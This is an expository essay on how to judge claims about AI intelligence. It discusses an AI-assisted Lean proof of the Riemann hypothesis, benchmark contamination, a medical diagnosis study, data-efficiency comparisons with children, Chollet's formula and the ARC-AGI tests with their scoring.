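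Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge chose the approach. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided the search to the corresponding situation in number theory. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", doing much of the technical work in an area he said he had not mastered. Alpöge was describing his own collaboration with Claude, and he works for the company that makes it.

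Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this problem matters more than earlier ones because people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a test for decades. The famous problems AI solved earlier might just have been the ones that happened to suit it. Shortly before the announcement, a forecasting site still put the likely date of a proof around 2035.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn:

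1. *Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis?* It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

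Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code doesn't assume what it is meant to prove. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result on other computers and later confirmed a shorter, 76,000-line version. Readers can therefore know that the proof is correct without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic.

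The proof relies heavily on existing mathematics. It is modeled on Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted points by building a function with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated *m* times at every point, there are at most *d*/*m* points. Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because finding them involves derivatives and a whole number has no obvious derivative.

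Alpöge and Claude imitated the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain about √*X* steps long, an idea that Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Theta lifts and the other tools listed in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), such as Galois representations, are not new. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

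The proof combines many known methods with at least one step that surprised an expert. Nobody can yet say how many other steps are new. Rubinstein has listed the published results that the Lean code uses, but his 265-page guide of 22 November still lacked prose proofs for thirteen steps, although the Lean proof was complete. Under the problem-solving definition, using known methods does not count against the result.

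Anthropic's work on the logic problem 3-SAT involved less human help. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of conditions, each on three true-or-false variables, and asks whether some choice of values meets them all. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Computer scientists had widely assumed that every method needs exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows in proportion to *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input during the search, though its training had presumably included decades of papers on such algorithms.

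Benchmark scores in mathematics are also very high. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is strong evidence that it can solve research-level problems whose answers are already known. But once the best model solves almost every problem on a benchmark, the benchmark can't measure how much better the next model is, just as Witmer's block board could not distinguish between six-year-olds.

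### Checking a benchmark score

Contamination matters even under a definition that sets no conditions on how a system gained its ability. Ana's three years of tutoring did not count against her. But the teacher used a hundred questions to estimate how she would do on thousands of others. If she had seen those hundred in advance, her 92 would be weak evidence of how she would do on the rest. A judge should therefore check how the model does on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A large drop suggests that the published score overstates the model's ability.

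Narrow preparation can make a test score misleading in the same way, even if nobody leaks an answer. Legg and Hutter point out that human intelligence tests assume the person taking them has more than a set of special methods for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. A computer could have only those methods and get a respectable IQ score while being almost useless for anything else.

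A faulty benchmark can make a model look worse than it is. In 2026 researchers at Yale University and elsewhere regraded six widely used physics benchmarks. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), physicists reviewed 250 answers that had been marked wrong and found that only 12 were real physics errors. The others were marked wrong because the questions contained mistakes or ambiguous definitions, the reference answers were wrong, or the graders had rejected correct answers.

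One leading model had scored about 32% on a benchmark called CritPt. It reached 94.4% on the 54 problems the researchers kept, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the set of problems had changed and the second figure is "pass@4", which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt would solve about 94% of problems at least once in four tries. The figure of 12 in 250 covers only answers marked wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a model got credit for a mistaken answer. Even so, anyone who had cited the original scores as proof that AI is poor at physics should withdraw that argument.

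The regrading covered only written problems with checkable answers. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He thinks the interesting part of physics begins earlier, when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it. He says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can carry out research from start to finish.

Ability can vary just as much between other kinds of work. Astra did far worse at operating a computer and on AutomationBench than on FrontierMath. As in Chollet's chess example, great skill in one field is good evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine. A claim about office work therefore needs evidence from office work. By Legg and Hutter's formula, a program that could prove the Riemann hypothesis and do nothing else would score about as badly as Deep Blue.

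### Allowing for human help

A result obtained by a person and a model together is evidence about the pair. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the blog Persiflage (2026), a number theorist writes that Alpöge is perhaps better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI. The post leaves open how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. The number theorist first compares him to someone who finds a book containing a proof in an endless library and takes it off the shelf, but withdraws the wording in a later note because it made Alpöge's part sound too passive. The number theorist also writes there of not knowing how to judge his achievement.

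The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it. Alpöge's incomplete understanding is useful evidence about Claude's ability, since he could hardly have supplied the steps he did not follow. But it does not show that Claude would have reached those steps without his choice of approach.

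Torres reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. To test how much the expert matters, one could give the same model the same problem and equal computing time with a single prompt, with guidance from an ordinary graduate student, and with guidance from a specialist. If the model succeeds only with the specialist's guidance, it is a powerful tool for specialists, but the result does not support a claim that it solves such problems alone.

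At Yale, Claude controls the laser pulses in an experiment on a rubidium atom and collects the data. The News International reports that such an experiment can produce in one night results that would take people a week. This report supports a claim about how fast Claude can run an experiment, but people chose the atom, built the apparatus and decided what to measure.

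## Comparing systems that know different amounts

One system may solve more problems than another because it reasons better or because it knows more, and the score alone does not show which. Under the knowledge-relative definition, only better reasoning counts as greater intelligence. For example, a detective shows more intelligence than a colleague with the same case file if she alone notices that the suspect's train ticket contradicts his alibi, but not if she solves the case because knowing the ticket inspector gave her extra information.

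Such a ranking holds only for the knowledge the two sides share. Ben did best with one chapter, but Ana might do better than him if both had to use thirty. A claim of this kind should therefore specify which knowledge it covers. Doing so also avoids some of the ambiguity Chen found in the word "memory", since a chapter contains the same rules no matter who studies it.

To test a claim, a judge has to list what each side knew beforehand, then either equalize that knowledge or allow for the difference. This list is fairly easy to make for a student with a shelf of textbooks, but close to impossible for a leading language model, because developers rarely publish what they train on. In practice, a judge can give both sides the same references, choose problems for which prior knowledge does not help, or count how much data each side took in.

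### Giving both sides the same references

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared an AI system with doctors on difficult medical cases. The system, MAI-DxO, is a harness in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system chooses questions and tests one step at a time and revises its hypotheses as results come in, whereas most medical AI examines everything at once.

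Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the test in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

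The 21 doctors in the 2025 version were generalists from the United States and Britain. They could not use references, because the published cases are online, and they got 19.9% right on average. The best doctor got 41%. The 2026 version also tested doctors with references. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that generalists got 22% right without references and 36% with textbooks and internet search, while MAI-DxO got 83%.

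Both sides started from the same description of the patient and could obtain the same findings by asking. The references also reduced the difference in what they could look up, but not in what they had already learned. A doctor who has never heard of a rare tumour may not know what to search for, while a model trained on thousands of case reports may suggest it at once. Ben and his classmates, by contrast, had learned their chapter before they saw any problems.

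The study also left out the specialists and teams who usually handle cases this hard, as the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. Nori and colleagues had made a similar point about their own results. In their view, the models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, which no single doctor can do, and they asked whether the models should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

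The gap of 47 percentage points is therefore good evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses these cases better than a lone generalist with a search engine, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning. On emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, a gap of 33 points. We would expect a smaller gap if knowledge of rare diseases explained part of the larger one, though the two sets of cases also differ in other ways.

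Microsoft announced the study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to Сизов, the company uses "medical superintelligence" to mean the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems at every stage of care. The study's comparison with generalists working alone could not show that ability. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the result only a step towards it.

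The study does contain a closer test of the knowledge-relative definition, because Microsoft ran the same models with and without the harness. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short, simple prompt, and MAI-DxO added about four points. Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to almost 69%. A model's weights are the same in both conditions, so its knowledge is nearly the same, and the improvement must come mostly from how the system uses that knowledge. The harness does add some knowledge through advice that doctors built into it, such as keeping a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and looking for evidence against the leading one.

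For example, in one case in the 2025 version, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. Inside the harness, the same model asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitizer. The patient admitted it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795.

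Any of these comparisons would be unreliable if the system had memorized the cases. Nori and colleagues therefore held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and found that the system did about as well on them as on the rest. Repeating this check on models with later cutoffs requires newer cases.

A stricter test could follow the teacher's method. Doctors would invent a family of diseases and write a handbook on them, and both sides would study it until they could state every entry. They would then see patients. General medical knowledge would still help, but neither side could have read about the diseases before the test.

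### Choosing problems for which knowledge should not help

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tries to remove knowledge from the test altogether. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) limits its games to ideas that almost everyone has from early childhood: objects persist and can collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go", so a player gains little from having read widely.

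It is hard to rule out any help from prior knowledge. The foundation's earlier puzzles use coloured grids, which language models receive as grids of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its instructions did not name the puzzles or say which number stood for which colour. The model's written reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, which is the correct code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained plenty of material about the puzzles. If so, the model's results are not directly comparable with those of a person seeing the puzzles for the first time.

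Even a perfectly clean test of this kind doesn't measure how well a system picks out the relevant facts from the many it knows. An experienced doctor, for example, knows thousands of facts and has to find the three that matter for a particular patient. A game that requires hardly any facts shows how well a system reasons with few of them, and another system might do better when there are many.

### Counting the data

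A judge who can't equalize what two systems know could try to measure how much data each has taken in and allow for the difference, but the verdict would then depend on the unit of measurement.

Comparing by word count favours the child, who learns from far fewer words than a language model. Recordings of American families suggest that a child hears about 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 28 million by the fourth birthday. Most leading AI companies do not say how much text they use for training, but Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At the typical English rate of three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, nearly a million times as many as the child has heard.

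Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who led AI research at Meta for many years, counts bytes instead and includes what the child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the eyes have sent the brain

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A token is roughly three bytes of text, so Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens come to 1.08 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the child receives. In an earlier version of the argument, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and compared the child with a model trained on only 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each. Under those assumptions, the child received more than fifty times as much data as the model.

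| What is counted | Four-year-old | Qwen3 | Who has had more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | at most 28 million | 27 trillion | The model, nearly a million times |
| Bytes with vision, 1 per fibre per second | 115 trillion | 108 trillion | About equal |
| Bytes with vision, 10 per fibre per second | 1,150 trillion | 108 trillion | The child, about eleven times |

Measurements on guinea-pig retinas, scaled up to the human eye, support a figure close to one byte. But a byte of vision and a byte of text are not equally useful. Most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment before, while a sentence in a textbook may state a result that took someone years to find. LeCun considers the repetition an advantage, because a learner needs regularities to discover. Children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason with almost none of this visual data. They also get a lot of information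 from touch and hearing, but a child's ability to learn can't depend on the volume of data from the eyes.

The amount of data a system takes in also differs from the amount of knowledge it keeps. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each occupies 2 × 10¹² bytes, about a fiftieth of the size of Qwen3's text, so it could not store all of that text word for word. A child also forgets most of what she sees. The amount of data taken in is better evidence of how efficiently each learns than of what each knows.

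### Whether evolution counts as training

All these figures for the child start at birth. One can object that evolution had already been training the brain for hundreds of millions of years. But the amount of trial and error that evolution went through is different from the amount of information it passed on. Countless animals lived and died, and a baby inherits hardly any trace of their lives except through its genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits to record:

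3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 million bytes

This is an upper bound on the information the DNA sequence can carry, and much of the sequence has nothing to do with the brain. Converted at the same rate as the model's text, the child's 28 million words come to about 110 million bytes. Adding the whole genome brings her total to just under 900 million bytes, and the model's text is still more than 100,000 times as large.

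The bound also limits what kind of knowledge a baby can be born with. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far too many for six billion bits to specify one by one, so the genome must mostly supply general rules for growing and adjusting them. But if a few instructions make a baby expect objects to stay solid, or pay attention to faces, they may greatly reduce the data it needs, so a small genome doesn't prove that the head start is small.

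Language models also have a head start, because researchers spent decades trying out designs and kept the ones that worked. Anyone who counts evolution's trial and error on the child's side of the comparison should count the researchers' trial and error on the model's side.

### How far human reasoning depends on knowledge

*ARC-AGI-3* claims that "human reasoning capability is not bound by domain knowledge." The foundation thinks reasoning models, by contrast, can automate a field only if their training covered it well and answers can be checked exactly. If this contrast holds, allowing for knowledge should matter a great deal when judging a model and very little when judging a person.

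Chess is a good test of this because people know very different amounts about it. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The middle-game positions came from real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

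Their explanation was that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and each chunk takes up only one place in short-term memory. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot connects remembering positions to the separate skill of finding good moves. De Groot found that masters examined about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps even fewer. But the masters thought of better moves to examine, while weaker players spent their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Much of what looks like superior reasoning in chess may therefore be knowledge of which moves are worth examining.

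The 1973 study had only three players, and later work corrected one of its findings. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group did better than the weakest on random boards in all but the 1973 study. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 points on chess's Elo rating scale, compared with about five pieces on real positions. Someone who knows more chunks will more often find one that has turned up by accident, so scrambling the board does not completely remove the benefit of knowing chess. Gobet and Simon also cite several studies in which chess players did no better than other people on general mental tests, which makes it unlikely that a better memory explains the original result.

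In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects evidence from harsher conditions. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers copied how the Yandruwandha made cakes from a fern called nardoo, but apparently left out steps that make it safe to eat. They ate plenty of it, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

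Burke and Wills were exhausted and had only weeks to find the answer, so their deaths are weak evidence about what people can work out. Another of Henrich's cases avoids this problem. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors presumably had normal human intelligence, and they had a strong motive to replace their lost kayaks and bows, but they did not know how to make either. They went without both for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

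The foundation could answer that all these people reasoned well and merely lacked some facts. That may be true, but it may also be true of a model that fails in a field its training did not cover. A test can show that people and models differ in this respect only if both know equally little. The foundation's games come close to that. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. That was strong evidence of this difference at the time, but by September Astra was scoring far higher.

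A weaker version of the statement still holds. People can start to reason usefully about something unfamiliar without any training in it, but how far they get depends heavily on what they or their teachers already know.

### How knowledge and reasoning build on each other

One could try to measure knowledge and reasoning separately in a single system by having a model answer at once, then giving it unlimited time to think. The first score mostly reflects knowledge already in the model's weights. The improvement reflects reasoning, but its size also depends on knowledge. A chess master will spend an extra hour on promising moves, while a beginner will spend much of it on hopeless ones.

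Reasoning can also produce knowledge. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, first learned from records of expert games to guess which moves were promising. It then used these guesses to guide a search through possible continuations, which found better moves than the guesses alone. It played against itself in this way many times, and training on the results improved its guesses, which made later searches more effective. Its successor AlphaZero did the same starting from only the rules.

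Developers of language models use a similar loop. They have a model attempt many problems, keep the solutions that a computer can verify, and train on those. This works best where the feedback is clear. Go has a winner and a Lean proof either passes or fails, but nobody can quickly check a new theory of inflation, and the number of possible theories is vast. At the beginning of 2025, language models rarely discovered anything both new and important to experts. The mathematical results of 2026 show that they can now make such discoveries in at least one field, and a later model can train on those proofs.

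This loop complicates the knowledge-relative definition. Suppose one system reasons about as well as today's models but has a library from three centuries in the future, and another reasons far better than any person but knows only what people knew in the year 600. The first would cure more patients next week, but the second would be more intelligent under this definition. If the second system stores what it works out, it may eventually have a large library too. A judge who then gives the first system a copy before the test would equalize their knowledge but hide where it came from. Similarly, Dev's rule for independent events would not help rank the four students once the teacher had written it on the board.

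## Judging a claim about learning efficiency

OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could play only 16 of the game's 100 or more characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try. Chollet uses the program as an example of skill that developers produced through large amounts of training. Its strong play was poor evidence that it could learn anything else.

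With enough data, developers can make a program skilled even if it barely learns. For example, a game-playing program could store every situation it has seen together with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. It would play badly with a thousand stored situations and superbly with enough to cover nearly everything that can happen, but it would be no better at learning than before. Nobody could build Block's conversation table, but this program could work wherever a computer can generate unlimited practice.

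### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, and gives a formula for it. With fewer subscripts than in the original, it is:

*I* = Avg [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ ( *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ) ]

The average is over tasks. A task can be anything that presents situations and scores the responses, such as chess or a puzzle. For each task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and *ω* is the value of reaching that level. Chollet says this value is subjective. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that mean nothing to people. So a judge has to choose weights, as with Legg and Hutter's sum.

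The sum is over curricula, the sequences of situations, responses and feedback from which the system learns. Each curriculum has a probability *p*, because the same learner may get helpful or confusing examples. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the credit.

The other terms use *H*(*s*), the length of the shortest program that produces *s*. This is the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's *K*. *H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when given *r* as input, so it is small if *r* contains most of *s*. Below, *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches skill *θ*, and *S*₀ is the system before it starts learning the task.

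*Generalization difficulty* is how much the system must add to the simplest rule that fits its training:

*GD* = *H*(*Sol* | *Train*, *S*₀) / *H*(*Sol*)

*Train* is the shortest program that gets every training situation right. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If *Train* still works after training, *GD* is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Chollet's formula gives *GD* as the part of the solution that training leaves unexplained, and the example agrees with the formula, although his wording describes *GD* as the part that training explains.

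*Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution that the system has at the start:

*P* = ( *H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | *S*₀) ) / *H*(*Sol*)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that is learning chess loses almost nothing by also knowing ten thousand recipes.

*Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives, added up over the steps of its training:

*E* = Σ ( *H*(*Sol* | *S*ₜ) − *H*(*Sol* | *S*ₜ, *data*ₜ) ) / *H*(*Sol*)

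*S*ₜ is the system at step *t*, and *data*ₜ is what it receives at that step. A repeated example adds nothing for a fast learner who already understood it, but it counts again for a slow learner who missed the point.

### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose Ana and Chloe both learn a new puzzle to the same standard, and the shortest program that solves it is 100 bits long. Ana's tutor taught her similar puzzles, so she starts with 70 of the bits. She lacks 30, but she misses some points the first time and has to see them again, so her experience comes to 50 bits. Chloe starts with 20 bits and lacks 80, but she learns each point the first time she sees it, so her experience comes to 80 bits.

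To keep the arithmetic simple, let *ω* × *θ* be 1 and let each girl have only one possible curriculum. Starting from what each already knew and the simplest rule that fits the examples, Ana needs 24 more bits to specify the solution and Chloe needs 50 more.

| | Ana | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, *E* | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Prior knowledge, *P* | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| *P* + *E* | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Generalization difficulty, *GD* | 0.24 | 0.5 |
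| Score, *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A teacher who recorded only experience would rank Ana first, because she needed less of it. If prior knowledge is also counted, Chloe's score is two and a half times Ana's. Ana's tutoring lowers her score by both adding to *P* and reducing *GD*. But Chloe would still lead if both had the same *GD*, because her *P* + *E* is smaller.

The formula can in theory compare learners with very different prior knowledge, as it does here, but Chollet thinks prior knowledge is too hard to measure in full and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. Both systems should also be able to learn the tasks, and the judge should set the level of skill in advance. Without a shared set of tasks, a program that could learn only one kind of puzzle might get a high average, because the average would leave out everything it cannot learn.

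### Wang's definition

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A cook faces these limits in an unfamiliar kitchen with half the ingredients missing and guests due in an hour. She has no time to look up every substitute, so she relies on what has worked before and changes her approach when something goes wrong. Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that experience has to drive the adaptation. The same person may solve the same problem differently next year because of what she has experienced since.

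Wang shares Chollet's view that intelligence lies in learning, but counts time and memory among the things a system may lack. Two systems might learn a puzzle from the same three examples, one in a minute and the other in a year. Chollet's formula would score them equally, though Chollet suggests people could add terms for time, energy or computing power. Under Wang's definition, the slow system has a weakness, because many problems have to be solved sooner. But Wang's definition sets a condition and doesn't give a score, so it is less useful for judging a claim that one system is more intelligent than another.

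Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, loosens the condition from "insufficient" resources to "limited" ones, so that ordinary machine learning can qualify. Xu still concludes that a typical system shows intelligence while it is training and none when people test it afterwards. That conclusion is hard to apply to a language model halfway through an unfamiliar game. Its weights are fixed, but its notes change and it may play better as it goes. Xu's account of adaptation requires better performance and a change inside the system, so such improvement seems to count as adaptation until the game ends and the notes disappear.

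A published reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because people judge animals and human experts that way.

### The grid puzzles

Chollet published the formula along with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test is meant to hold some of the formula's terms constant, since nobody can calculate them. Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second one exactly.

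The small number of examples limits experience. The rules use only ideas from early childhood, so that people and machines start with similar knowledge. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 private, so that developers could not write the solutions into their programs. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and between them solved every one.

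Machines took years to catch up. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks by trying combinations of operations that people had written by hand. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made the next large advance. Models that answer without reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

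ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. At least two untrained people solved every puzzle. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry had reached 91.25% by December 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

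Part of this progress may come from training on many similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, then train it on its own solutions that pass a computer's check. NVIDIA's team, which won the 2025 competition, openly used synthetic puzzles. The foundation believes that the leading commercial models were also trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. Its published evidence is that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code, which doesn't show how many puzzles that model had trained on or how much they helped.

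In 2019 Chollet wrote that a good test should avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will, a condition the grid puzzles no longer met. The foundation has also had to guard the private puzzles from the companies whose models it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 while Anthropic's data-retention rules would have applied to the private puzzles.

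### How ARC-AGI-3 counts learning

Marking each answer right or wrong also didn't measure how fast anyone learned. Chollet had suggested letting the solver keep asking for new examples and counting how much feedback it needed, much as the teacher did with Chloe's puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, applies a similar idea to games.

There are 135 games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the goal is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. Each game starts with an easy level, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned earlier. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private.

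The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, usually ten to a game. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and they could try each game only once. A game qualified if at least two people finished it without help. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games. In 145 of those attempts, or 42%, the player finished the game. All ten players finished one game, but only two of fourteen finished another.

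For each level a player completes, the score depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and an AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks a system that needs twice as many actions as a person should get less than half the credit. A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure, in case a system finds a trick by chance. Later levels count for more, with the fifth worth five times as much as the first. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

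The 1% example does not occur in the foundation's own runs, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. A model that finishes a level just within that limit scores 4%. So when a model's total is below 1%, it is mainly because the model failed to finish levels.

The human figure was at first the second-best player's count on each level. The foundation later replaced it with the median count among people who completed the level, after finding that one lucky early choice could set a standard that even good players could not match. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but it affects what a high score means. A system that scores 100% has matched the median successful player, not the best, though many people never finished the level.

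### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 recordings of these two models, describes cases where they detected that a key turned an object but never worked out what turning it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply, so their prior knowledge made them perform worse. Sometimes a model won the first level with a wrong theory and then applied that theory to the second.

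Scores rose quickly in the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra received two scores in September, one for each harness.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
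| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for November come from two posts by Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, run with the provider's harness, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won.

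Astra's notes help explain the improvement. Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One note listed the player's position, the direction it was facing (west) and what it was carrying (nothing). Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called the result vindicating.

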